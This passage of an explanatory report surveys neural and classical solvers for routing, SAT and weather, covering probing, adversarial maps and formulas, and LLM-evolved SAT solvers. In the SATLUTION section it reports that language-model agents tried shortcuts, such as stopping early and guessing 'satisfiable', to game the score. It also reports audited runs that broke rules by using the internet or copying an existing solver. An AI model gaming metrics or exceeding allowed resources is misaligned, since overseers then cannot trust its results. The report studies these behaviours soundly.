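The optimality gap of a tour is the percentage by which it is longer than the shortest tour, so computing it requires knowing the shortest tour's length. Another test can show that a tour is not optimal without that knowledge. It uses the convex hull of the cities, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them all. When distances are straight lines in a plane, an optimal tour visits the corners of the hull in their order around it, possibly with inner cities in between, so a tour that visits the corners in a different order is not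 optimal.

The shortest tour visits the corners of the convex hull in order. In a unit square with corners A, B, C and D in order, the tour A–C–B–D–A uses both diagonals and two sides, so its length is 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Let X be the point where the diagonals cross. Because a straight line is the shortest path between two points, AB is shorter than AX + XB, and CD is shorter than CX + XD, so AB and CD together are shorter than the two diagonals. Replacing the diagonals with those sides gives the optimal tour A–B–C–D–A, of length 4, which the original tour exceeds by 21%. The same argument shortens any tour that crosses itself, and a tour that visits the hull corners out of order must cross itself.

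A tour that fails the test is not the shortest, but one that passes may still be far from optimal because the test ignores the order of the inner cities.

### Results on 500 cities

Askari and colleagues took networks trained on maps of 100 cities scattered uniformly over a square and ran them on maps of 500 cities from seven distributions. One distribution was uniform, and the others clustered the cities or pushed, pulled or lined up some of them. They also retrained POMO on clustered maps. Each cell below gives the average gap to Concorde's tour, followed by the percentage of tours that violated hull order.

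| Distribution | AM | POMO | LEHD | POMO trained on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20.95 / 0.96 | 34.01 / 16.34 | 1.62 / 15.26 | 24.56 / 3.00 |
| Clustered | 51.78 / 25.04 | 43.54 / 59.50 | 5.41 / 47.98 | 24.71 / 3.00 |
| Mixed | 21.33 / 1.04 | 35.67 / 34.04 | 2.30 / 19.46 | 25.15 / 8.00 |
| Grid | 21.14 / 0.10 | 26.94 / 8.88 | 1.77 / 19.22 | 22.19 / 3.00 |
| Expansion | 18.27 / 0.00 | 34.72 / 1.72 | 2.72 / 3.52 | 24.14 / 0.00 |
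| Explosion | 18.78 / 0.52 | 33.14 / 3.16 | 2.05 / 5.46 | 24.92 / 2.00 |
| Implosion | 34.14 / 1.36 | 32.98 / 16.46 | 3.80 / 35.60 | 24.21 / 5.00 |

Increasing the number of cities hurt AM and POMO more than most of the changes in distribution did. On uniform maps, POMO's gap was 0.85% at 100 cities, 4.22% at 200, 34.01% at 500 and 51.84% at 1,000. AM was worse than POMO at 100 cities, with a gap of 4.35%, but better at 500. As with the networks that imitated binary search, performance at the training size did not predict which network would do better on larger inputs. LEHD's gap rose only from 0.57% at 100 cities to 3.21% at 1,000.

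The hull-order test is good at detecting a bad tour, but the percentage of violations is a poor measure of how bad a solver's tours are. AM's tours on the expansion maps never violated hull order, yet they were 18% too long. LEHD's tours were much shorter but violated hull order more often than AM's on every distribution. One crossing near the edge of the map is enough for a violation, and LEHD's tours of 500 uniformly distributed cities contain 0.75 crossings on average, compared with 50 for POMO's.

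### Sweeping around the map

Askari and colleagues measured the direction from the start city to the current one at every step, averaged over many maps, to see how the networks construct their tours. The direction turned steadily clockwise with POMO and anticlockwise with AM. LEHD showed no consistent direction.

Any tour that respects hull order goes around the map once, and its length is the same in either direction, so sweeping clockwise does not in itself make a tour longer. Because the measurement averages across maps, it detects a constant direction better than it detects sweeping. A solver that went clockwise on half of the maps and anticlockwise on the rest would appear to have no direction.

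The second habit hurts performance more. Askari and colleagues divided each map into layers by repeatedly removing the cities on the convex hull of those that remained. They then counted how often a tour left the outermost layers, got at least halfway to the deepest one, and came back out. AM and POMO did this far more often than LEHD. The AM and POMO tours run from the edge of the map towards the middle and back, a little further around each time, roughly like the petals of a flower. POMO wastes little distance this way on a uniform map of 100 cities, but on a clustered map many of these trips jump between clusters.

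Askari and colleagues attribute the rigid pattern to the light decoder, which has only one layer to account for the current position. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because LEHD differs from the other two models in its training as well as its decoder. The direction of the sweep looks more like an accident of training. On delivery problems, where several vehicles leave from a depot, POMO still moves clockwise, but AM's usual anticlockwise tendency becomes a mild clockwise one.

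A solver with a fixed direction and pattern may produce a different tour when the map is rotated, even though rotation changes no distances and leaves the best tour the same. Askari and colleagues gave each network six rotations of every map and recorded the difference between its largest and smallest gap. On clustered maps of 500 cities, this difference averaged 2.9 percentage points for LEHD, 20.6 for POMO and 101.5 for AM. Rotation can be used to test a solver even when the best tour is unknown, because if two tours of the same map differ in length, the longer one is not optimal.

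### Retraining POMO on clusters

When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered maps, it kept its clockwise direction but made most of its trips in and out within one cluster before moving to the next. On clustered maps of 500 cities, its gap fell from 43.54% to 24.71% and its hull violations from 59.5% to 3%. The gap also fell on the other six distributions, including the uniform one used to train the original network. These results are good evidence that the training maps shaped the habit.

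Retraining reduced the gap on every distribution at 20, 500 and 1,000 cities but not at the sizes in between, although Askari and colleagues describe gains on every distribution. At 100 cities, it cut the gap on clustered maps from 7.00% to 2.61% but raised it on uniform maps from 0.85% to 3.18%. On uniform maps of 200 cities, the gap rose from 4.22% to 7.83%. A user with uniform maps of 50 to 200 cities would do better with the original network. Retraining also left POMO with gaps of more than 22% on all seven distributions at 500 cities, which is worse than AM on five of them. LEHD's gaps were much smaller to begin with, and clustered training brought them below 2% on all seven.

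### Probing LEHD for later moves

LEHD picks only the next city at each step, but its tours would be better if it took account of where the route goes afterwards. One way to look for information about the later route inside LEHD is a linear probe, a very simple model trained to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers while the network stays fixed. LEHD holds a list of 128 numbers, r, for each unvisited city, and the probe computes the score W·r + b, where W is a list of 128 weights and b is a constant. Askari and colleagues trained one probe to give the highest score to the city that LEHD itself would visit two steps later, another for three steps, and so on.

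The table below shows how often probes of the fifth decoder layer picked the right city on maps of 100 cities. The lower row counts only the steps where LEHD's next move was not to the nearest unvisited city.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Next city not the nearest | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

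Probes of AM and POMO did nearly as well one step ahead but much worse from the second step onwards.

These accuracies are correlations and could arise without any planning. The city a tour reaches in two steps is usually close to the current one, and *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, an earlier study, showed that linear probes can read distances between cities from AM, POMO and LEHD. A probe for later moves might therefore succeed largely by picking out nearby cities.

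The lower row of the table rules out the simplest version of this, in which LEHD always goes to the nearest city, but not every rule based on distance. For example, when LEHD passes over the nearest city, that city is a reasonable guess for the step after. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (2025) also used a probe to test whether a network could tell the best next edge from the shortest one, but only for the current step.

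### Changing LEHD's representations

To test whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues changed it and observed which city LEHD chose next. They took LEHD's two highest-scoring candidates for the next city, forced it to choose the second, and recorded the cities it visited afterwards. They then returned to the original step and altered the numbers for those later cities along the direction the probes had learned, leaving the numbers for both candidates unchanged. If LEHD ignored later cities, this should not have affected its choice between the two candidates.

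LEHD's scores shifted towards the second candidate. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect, and neither did changes to cities much further along the route. The changes were moderate, about a quarter the size of the original representation. This is causal evidence that LEHD's choice depends on its representations of later cities. However, the experiment measured the average shift in scores, not how often LEHD would choose a different city.

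Another experiment moved the cities instead of altering the network's internals. Pulling the later cities on the second-choice route closer together increased LEHD's preference for that route, while moving cities at random made no clear difference. POMO's preference shifted in the same direction, but much less.

Activation patching is another causal method, in which researchers replace some of a network's internal numbers with numbers from elsewhere and observe what changes. Askari and colleagues replaced the embedding of the start city with that of another visited city. A tour must end where it began, so a solver that plans its return should leave the cities near the start until late. If the replacement makes the start appear to lie on the opposite side, the solver should visit the remaining cities in roughly the reverse order.

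They measured the longest sequence of cities that appeared in the same order before and after the change, as a fraction of the remaining cities, and repeated this with the original order reversed. When the replacement lay within 30 degrees of the true start, as seen from the current city, LEHD's forward score was 0.77 and its reversed score 0.15. At 150 to 180 degrees, the forward score fell to 0.39 and the reversed score rose to 0.54. LEHD therefore tended to reverse its route, though far from perfectly. POMO's forward score stayed at about 0.96 at every angle, so its route hardly depends on where the start city appears to be.

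AM falls between them. When it chose its own start city, its forward score in the first half of the tour fell from 0.63 to 0.38 as the angle grew, but the reversed score only reached 0.26. AM and POMO behave similarly, since both sweep around the map and move in and out, but they respond differently to the same intervention.

### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Probes can find only the patterns a researcher thinks to test for. A sparse autoencoder searches a network's internal numbers for patterns without the researcher choosing them in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each embedding x as a longer list z, sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero, and is trained to reconstruct x from those k entries. A single number in the original network is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Each entry of z, called a feature, tends to represent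 one recognisable pattern because the autoencoder can use only a few entries at a time.

Narad and colleagues trained the same kind of network as AM on uniform maps of 100 cities, where its tours came within about 1% of optimal. They then trained an autoencoder on embeddings from 100,000 maps. It had four times as many features as the embedding had dimensions, and a tenth of them could be active at once. When they plotted each feature's activity over ten maps at a time, some features were active on cities on the convex hull, some in dense regions, and some on one side of a line or curve that divided the map.

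This fits the view that such networks learn geometry relevant to good tours, but the evidence is weaker than for LEHD. Narad and colleagues call their analysis primarily correlational and did not test whether switching a feature off changes the route. They also chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable the features looked. On uniform maps, hull cities always lie near the edge of the square, so a feature that responded only to a city's coordinates could look like a hull detector. Testing the feature on maps with a different outline would show whether it responds to the hull or only to coordinates.

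### Maps chosen to make a solver fail

*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) tested POMO on maps designed to make it perform badly, unlike the maps discussed so far. Zhou, Cao and colleagues started from uniform maps and repeatedly moved the cities in directions that made POMO's tours worse, according to the gradients used in training. On 1,000 maps of 100 cities, POMO's average gap rose from 0.144% to 35.8%, even with the usual eight copies of each map. LKH3, the current version of LKH, had a gap of 0.002% on the altered maps.

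That comparison favours LKH3, because the maps were designed to defeat POMO. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested each solver with a separate attacker. It used the asymmetric version of the problem, in which the distance from one city to another may differ from the distance back. The attacker could only halve distances, and it chose ones that the solver's current tour did not use. Halving a distance can't make the best tour longer, so if the solver then returns a longer tour than before, its result must be further from the optimum. This can be established without knowing the optimum.

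On maps of 100 cities, the strongest attacker in most of the tests, itself a trained network, lengthened the tours by these amounts:

| Solver | Type | Increase in tour length |
|---|---|---|
| LKH3 | hand-designed | 0.6% |
| MatNet | neural network | 2.0% |
| Furthest insertion | hand-designed | 4.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | hand-designed | 5.0% |

Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city, and furthest insertion repeatedly adds the city furthest from the current tour. Both rules are easy to understand completely, yet they were the easiest to defeat. LKH3 is probably harder to defeat because it keeps improving a complete tour, as Lu and colleagues suggest, whereas the two simple rules and MatNet never revise a choice.

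Training on altered maps reverses much of the decline in performance. When Zhou and colleagues continued training POMO on maps designed to make it fail, its gap on the altered test maps fell from 35.8% to 0.39%, but its gap on ordinary maps rose from 0.144% to 0.365%. They avoided this rise by training three copies together, using another network to assign training maps to each copy, and keeping the best of the three tours. The gap was then 0.118% on ordinary maps, 0.236% on the altered ones, and 0.217% on new maps designed to make the three copies fail.

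Despite these gains, the network's answers are neither better nor faster than Concorde's on maps of 100 or 200 cities, and they come without a proof that the routes are the shortest. In Zhou and colleagues' timings, the three copies took 0.3 minutes on a graphics processor for 1,000 maps of 100 cities, and Concorde solved the same maps exactly in the same time. At 200 cities, the three copies took 1.5 minutes and Concorde took 0.6.

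### How far each kind of solver depends on its inputs

It might be fairer to test learned solvers on problems where the same customers keep returning, as they do for many delivery companies. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) fixed a set of between 200 and 10,000 locations and drew every training and test map of 100 locations from it. The paper compared several networks with LKH3 and with HGS, a leading hand-designed solver for delivery problems in which each vehicle has a limited capacity.

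Training on the recurring locations did not consistently help. Three of the learned solvers also had versions trained on the full distribution, and the versions trained on recurring locations did better in 13 of 24 comparisons. For POMO, training on recurring locations cut the gap from 3.3% to 1.7% on one set of travelling salesman maps but raised it from 0.14% to 1.2% on uniform maps.

On the travelling salesman problem, no network beat LKH3 by more than 0.01%. The best network, BQ, came within about 0.1% of it on several sets. But on one set of delivery problems, three learned solvers beat HGS, by as much as 4.2% with 50 seconds per problem. That margin is surprising for problems with 100 customers, especially as LKH3 and HGS came within 0.2% of each other on the same set. Anyone with the routes could check the result by adding up the route lengths and vehicle loads. On the other six delivery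 sets, every learned solver did worse than HGS at every time limit. Classical solvers also had the smallest gap on all but one of the routing sets in FrontierCO.

Hand-designed solvers also depend on the distribution, but usually less. With 0.7 seconds per delivery problem, LKH3's gap to HGS ranged from 0.6% to 3.0% across the seven sets, while BQ's ranged from 1.6% to 6.2%. NeuOpt, a network that improves existing routes, had gaps from 6% to 34%.

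### Whether the explanations predict failures

A good explanation of a solver should let someone predict a failure before seeing it, and the account of POMO's in-and-out sweep does this only in part. Askari and colleagues use the sweep to explain why POMO does badly on clustered maps, but they proposed this explanation in the same study that measured the failure. The account is also incomplete, because POMO sweeps in and out on uniform maps of 100 cities too, where its tours are less than 1% too long. AM has a similar pattern but loses much less performance than POMO on uniform maps of 500 cities.

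The retraining experiment comes closer to a prediction. If POMO's habit came from its training maps, then different maps should have produced a different habit, and they did. On uniform maps, the retrained network produced worse tours at 50, 100 and 200 cities, as one would expect from a habit that suits clusters, but better tours at 20, 500 and 1,000 cities. For LEHD, the idea that it plans its return to the start correctly predicted the direction in which patching would change its route. However, patching is an artificial intervention, and the prediction did not identify any ordinary map on which LEHD fails.

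The worst failures in these studies came from automated search. Zhou and colleagues used gradients to find maps on which POMO's tours were 36% too long, without relying on any explanation of how POMO works. The sweep also suggests a hard map that a person could design by hand, with cities along a spiral whose turns are widely spaced. The best tour would mostly follow the spiral, but trips between the edge and the middle would repeatedly cross from one turn to the next. POMO should therefore do much worse on a spiral of 100 cities than on 100 uniformly distributed cities, and LEHD's performance should drop less. None of the seven distributions that Askari and colleagues tested has this shape.

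## Boolean satisfiability: guesses, proofs and evolved solvers

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers turn many practical questions into such formulas, including whether two circuits compute the same function and which versions of software packages can work together.

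A SAT solver receives the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, let A mean that Ana works on Sunday and B that Ben does:

1. A or B
2. not A or B
3. A or not B
4. not A or not B

If both work, clauses 1 to 3 are true, which anyone can check by substituting the values. Clause 4 is then false. Each of the other three assignments also makes one clause false, so the four clauses together are unsatisfiable.

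Trying every assignment is practical only for small formulas, since 40 variables already allow about a trillion. A solver that answers "satisfiable" can supply the assignment it found, which can be checked in one pass through the clauses. "Unsatisfiable" means that every assignment fails, so no single assignment can confirm it, and anyone who distrusts the solver needs a proof.

### How a classical solver searches

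Nearly all modern hand-designed SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver first picks a value for a variable, say A = true. It then propagates the consequences. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Here clause 2 forces B to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

After such a conflict, the solver works out which decisions led to it. A = true alone was enough, so the solver learns the clause "not A" and adds it to the formula. It then jumps back, undoing decisions until the learned clause forces a value. If it had made fifty unrelated decisions before trying A, it would undo all fifty, because "not A" holds regardless of them. With A false, clause 1 forces B to be true and clause 3 becomes false. This conflict doesn't depend on any decision, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

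Learned clauses stop the solver from repeating a mistake elsewhere in the search. A competitive solver also has rules for choosing the next variable, restarting the search, deleting learned clauses that seem useless and simplifying the formula. Most of these rules are heuristics that designers tune on benchmarks.

### Proofs that a small program can check

To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, a CDCL solver writes each learned clause to a file. The last one is the empty clause, which has no literals and so is never true. In the example, the file contains "not A" and then the empty clause. A checker tests "not A" by assuming the opposite, A = true, and propagating. It reaches a false clause, so "not A" follows from the formula, and the checker adds it to the formula's clauses. Propagation now produces a false clause without any assumption, which confirms the empty clause. The checker makes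 no decisions, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver.

DRAT, a widely used format for these proofs, also lets the solver delete clauses to keep the checker's list short. It accepts some clauses that do not follow from the formula, which solvers need for certain simplifications, provided that adding them cannot eliminate every solution. To justify a clause C that contains a literal x, the checker takes each existing clause D that contains "not x" and confirms by propagation that C or the rest of D must be true. Changing x to true in a solution that violates C therefore satisfies C, and every such D stays true because of its other literals.

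Faults in hand-written solvers gave people a reason to demand proofs. In 2010 Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere ran solvers on randomly generated formulas and found defects that caused crashes, invalid assignments and wrong answers. The annual SAT Competition now requires every solver in its main track to supply certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. Organisers cannot always check proofs. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page for a related contest, warns that "unsatisfiable" answers there are unreliable because the only check is that no other solver found a solution.

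### NeuroSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a neural network, NeuroSAT, to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. It represents the formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause, and an edge wherever a literal occurs in a clause. Each node holds 128 numbers. In each round, the network updates each clause's numbers using those of its literals, then each literal's numbers using those of its clauses and its negation. After 26 rounds, the network converts each literal's numbers into a vote, and the average vote determines the answer. The network uses one update rule for all literals and another for all clauses, so it can run on a formula of any size.

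Selsam and colleagues trained the network with only one bit per formula, satisfiable or not. To prevent it from relying on crude statistics, they generated the formulas in pairs. They added random clauses until a classical solver found the formula unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to get a satisfiable version. With 40 variables, each formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two formulas in a pair differ in only one literal.

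In 2018, NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. On a satisfiable formula, most literals vote "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for several rounds, and then nearly all switch to "satisfiable" with high confidence. The literals' numbers then fall into two clusters, which correspond to true and false in a satisfying assignment. Selsam and colleagues used these clusters to obtain valid assignments for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, although the network's training had included no assignments.

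NeuroSAT therefore seems to search for a solution and answer "unsatisfiable" until it finds one. Longer runs support this account. It solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in the usual number of rounds and 25% in four times as many. Its confidence that a formula is unsatisfiable never becomes high, and it provides no proof. The published accuracies imply that about 22% of its "unsatisfiable" answers are wrong when half of the formulas are satisfiable, as in this test.

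The same design learned a different mechanism when it was trained on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. This network reached 100% accuracy. Selsam and colleagues believe it had memorised the three patterns, and they found no evidence that it had learned a general method for proving unsatisfiability.

NeuroSAT was never competitive with classical solvers, but researchers still use it for comparison. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) includes a version trained to reproduce a known satisfying assignment instead of only predicting whether a formula is satisfiable.

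### Changes that cannot alter the answer

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether NeuroSAT stays accurate when its formulas change slightly. They had reason to doubt it because of how training formulas are produced. Labelling random formulas requires a solver, which becomes too slow on large ones. A fast generator that produces formulas with known answers covers only an easier part of the problem and may leave superficial clues to the answer. If the test formulas come from the same generator as the training formulas, a model can score well despite both weaknesses.

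Someone who changes a formula normally has to solve it again to know the new answer. Geisler and colleagues avoided this by using changes that provably preserve the answer:

- In a satisfiable formula, adding a literal to a clause only makes the clause easier to satisfy. Removing literals is also safe if each clause keeps one that is true in a known solution.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, removing a literal from a clause only makes the clause harder to satisfy.
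- An unsatisfiable formula also stays unsatisfiable when someone adds clauses, because the original contradiction remains.

The attack represented the presence of each literal in each clause as a number between 0 and 1. It used gradients to shift these numbers in the direction that increased NeuroSAT's error, then converted the result back into an ordinary formula. It could change up to 5% of the literals, or add 25% more clauses to an unsatisfiable formula.

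NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas fell below 20%. Changing 0.2% of the literals was enough to bring it below 50%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. NeuroSAT typically settled on its answer after about 15 rounds on an unmodified formula, but it almost never reached the right answer on a modified one.

NeuroSAT was much more robust on unsatisfiable formulas. Removing literals fooled it on 30% of them, and accuracy barely fell below 50% even on larger formulas. Geisler and colleagues' conclusion that changing 5% of the literals fools NeuroSAT on the "overwhelming majority" of instances is therefore true only of satisfiable ones. For satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas combined, accuracy on those with 10 to 40 variables fell from 89.1% to 50.0%.

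The failures on satisfiable formulas are also more harmful, because a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" from NeuroSAT comes with nothing the user can check. When it wrongly answers "satisfiable", a user who asks for an assignment will find that none of its suggestions works.

Geisler and colleagues then continued training NeuroSAT for ten more passes through the data, with modified formulas included. For comparison, they trained another copy on 10% more ordinary data. Accuracies were as follows:

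| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| SATLIB, a public collection | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Adversarial training recovered only about 4 of the 39 percentage points lost on the smaller formulas, whereas similar training removed nearly all of the damage in the routing network POMO. It also helped slightly on larger unmodified formulas, but results on SATLIB varied too much between runs to show a clear difference. Training on formulas modified as strongly as in the attack made NeuroSAT worse, so Geisler and colleagues had to use weaker modifications. They suspect that the network is not expressive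 enough. In principle, a network could be both accurate and robust here, because the modified formulas all have correct labels.

The same paper applies the idea to the travelling salesman problem by adding a city Z between two neighbours, P and Q, on the best tour. This adds PZ + ZQ − PQ to the tour's length. If inserting Z between every other pair of cities would add more, the old tour with Z inserted is the new best tour, because removing Z from any shorter tour would leave one shorter than the old best. Adding five such cities to 20-city maps raised one network's optimality gap above 2%. Another network predicted whether a tour of at most a given length existed, and the attack made its prediction wrong in most cases where one did.

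### Language models that rewrite a classical solver

Since about 2024, researchers have also used language models to change the code of CDCL solvers. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes a change, a computer compiles the new solver and times it on sample formulas, and the results guide the next proposal. AlphaEvolve, covered in the section on evolved programs, searches for programs in a similar way.

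Early systems let a language model rewrite only selected heuristics. AutoSAT, by Sun and others, beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets and the stronger Kissat on four. For its successor, AutoModSAT, Sun, Ye and colleagues divided a solver into modules that a model could edit more easily. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) reports that AutoModSAT improved on the unmodified solver by 40% and on leading solvers by 30%.

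SATLUTION, a system from Nvidia, edits whole solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. Over 70 cycles, the agents planned and made changes and received results on the 400 formulas from that year's contest. The researchers then ran the final solvers on the 2025 formulas, which they had not used in the search. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, the best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, compared with 334 and 331 for the top two solvers in the 2025 competition. The 2025 benchmark had 400 formulas, according to SAT Competition slides, so the best evolved solver led the winner by about three percentage points.

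Yu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on faster hardware than the official contest used. They call the 2025 winners "human-designed", but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists the first-placed solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, among those whose developers used language models to improve existing code. The comparison is therefore partly between two solvers of the same kind.

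Each new version had to pass two rounds of tests before the agents received any speed results. It first had to compile and solve 115 simple formulas without crashing. It then ran on past competition formulas with known answers, while separate programs checked every assignment and DRAT proof. In total, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the correctness or proof checks, and nine were significantly slower. No version that passed the tests gave a wrong answer on the competition benchmarks.

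These checks also blocked metric gaming, in which a solver raises its score without solving the formulas it is given. In early trials without fixed rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable. Yu and colleagues also withheld the competition's score, PAR-2, until after cycle 33 so that the agents would not exploit it. PAR-2 counts an unsolved formula as twice the time limit. Agents working without human help often struggled, and people fixed some memory errors and steered the overall strategy in later stages.

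Nobody can say exactly why the evolved solvers are faster. Yu and colleagues list plausible causes, such as more compact storage of clauses and rules that adjust the effort spent on shortening clauses as the search goes on. But the changes added more than 10,000 lines and affect one another, so Yu and colleagues could not measure how much any single change contributed. Green and colleagues describe SATLUTION as closed-source, so outsiders cannot look for the reasons in its code, and the evidence for its overall speed comes from benchmark results.

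### Solvers written for one family of formulas

In 2026, Green and colleagues instead had an agent write new solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas with a common origin. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see 80% of the formulas in each family, and its solvers were tested on the rest. Each solver cost $37 on average. For each of 189 families, they compared the new solver with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the formulas the agent could see.

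The specialised solvers did better on 121 families, and their PAR-2 scores were better by a geometric mean of 12 times. Including the time needed to check assignments and proofs reduced this to five times. In one family, the specialised solver went from 917 times better to more than three times worse, because its proofs were quick to write but slow to check.

It is often easy to explain why these solvers are fast. Many recover the original problem from the clauses and solve it directly. For example, one solver takes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard, identifies the rooks and the board, and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. A CDCL solver does not reconstruct the chessboard and must derive the contradiction clause by clause. Green and colleagues found new combinations of known algorithms in the programs, but no new algorithms. However, they relied on language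 models to classify the nearly 500,000 lines of code in their survey.

Specialisation makes the solvers vulnerable to distribution shift. The worst result was on a family whose test set contained one formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any training formula in that family. The specialist's score was about 10,000 times worse than the general solver's with that formula included, and 14 times better without it. Most specialists check whether a formula has the structure they expect and return "unknown" if it does not. Green and colleagues tried one on 16 new circuit comparisons. It was faster than the usual tool on eight but could not handle the other eight, while the usual tool completed all 16.

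Green and colleagues built a solver from more than a hundred prototype specialists, and it won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) names another solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the winner of the main track, with 276 formulas solved. The competition now has separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers.

### Learned speed and learned answers

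Training or search that shapes only a solver's heuristics affects how long the solver takes. Choosing the wrong variable delays a CDCL solver, but a satisfying assignment or a DRAT proof is valid however the solver found it. In NeuroSAT, by contrast, the weights determine the answer, and "unsatisfiable" comes with no proof. In 2019 Selsam and Bjørner instead used a simplified NeuroSAT to guide a classical solver, so the network's mistakes could slow the solver but not make its answer wrong. In the learned database index discussed earlier, the model's errors likewise affect speed but not correctness.

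Rewritten code can be trusted only if someone checks its answers. Green and colleagues tried each specialist on families it was not written for, and the checkers rejected answers in seven combinations of solver and family. One rejection exposed a real fault in a solver that read long clauses in blocks of 64 kilobytes. It dropped a minus sign that fell exactly at the end of a block, which turned "not x" into "x". Like the overflow in Java's binary search, the fault appeared only on unusually large inputs. The other six were false alarms, caused by a bug in a program that prepares proofs for the formally verified checker.

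Proof checking does not catch every kind of cheating. A submission that includes an existing solver can produce valid proofs, so the checks would not reveal that its speed came from someone else's program. Green and colleagues audited 567 runs, found seven that broke the rules by using the internet or including an existing solver in the submitted code, and reran all seven.

Green and colleagues found that tools for verifying software and circuits often run SAT solvers without generating proofs, which saves time. A fault in an evolved solver could then produce a wrong answer that nobody notices. KIT also entered a version of its parallel solver Mallob that checked proofs as it ran. This version performed significantly worse than the unchecked one, though part of the gap may come from the different CDCL solver it used internally.

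## Weather forecasting: learned models against physics-based models in extreme events

A weather forecast can't be proved correct when it is issued, but researchers can measure average accuracy very well because they can compare forecasts with new outcomes across the globe every day. Learned models now have better average accuracy than the best physics-based models. Record heat and the strongest hurricanes are too rare to affect the average much, and researchers disagree about which kind of model forecasts them better.

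### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each cell. It uses equations for the motion of air and the conservation of mass, energy and moisture to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast time. Clouds, turbulence and other processes can be smaller than a cell, so scientists add approximate formulas for their average effect.

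The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based model that most researchers use for comparison, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *MAUSAM* (2025) describes two versions from 2022, a single forecast called HRES with a grid spacing of 9 km and an ensemble of 50 forecasts at 18 km. The ensemble members start from slightly different conditions because small errors in the starting state grow with time. The spread between members indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

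A learned model is a neural network trained, without equations of motion, to take the state of the atmosphere at one or two moments and return the state some hours later, usually six. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten or fifteen days. WeatherNext Cyclones, introduced in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), describes each state by 84 values at every point of a quarter-degree grid, or about 87 million numbers. Learned models are fast. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) produces a ten-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025).

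Learned models still depend on physics-based ones for their data. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of global weather over several decades. ERA5 combines observations with output from a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between measurements. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that ECMWF produces in a similar way. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the first models to forecast directly from observations are only now emerging.

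### What the training score rewards

Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability, with winds of 100 km/h in the town that is hit and 20 km/h in the other. A forecast that picks one town is right half of the time and otherwise wrong by 80 km/h in both towns, so its mean squared error is half of 80², or 3,200. A forecast of 60 km/h for both towns is always wrong by 40 km/h, so its mean squared error is 40², or 1,600. This is the lowest possible, because the expected squared error for each town, ½(x − 100)² + ½(x − 20)², is smallest at x = 60.

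If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, a model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast half a storm in each. Neither town will have that weather, and the forecast never reaches a warning threshold of, say, 90 km/h. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, and AIFS Single, the first operational version of AIFS, were both trained on squared error. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it would put a whole storm in one of the towns.

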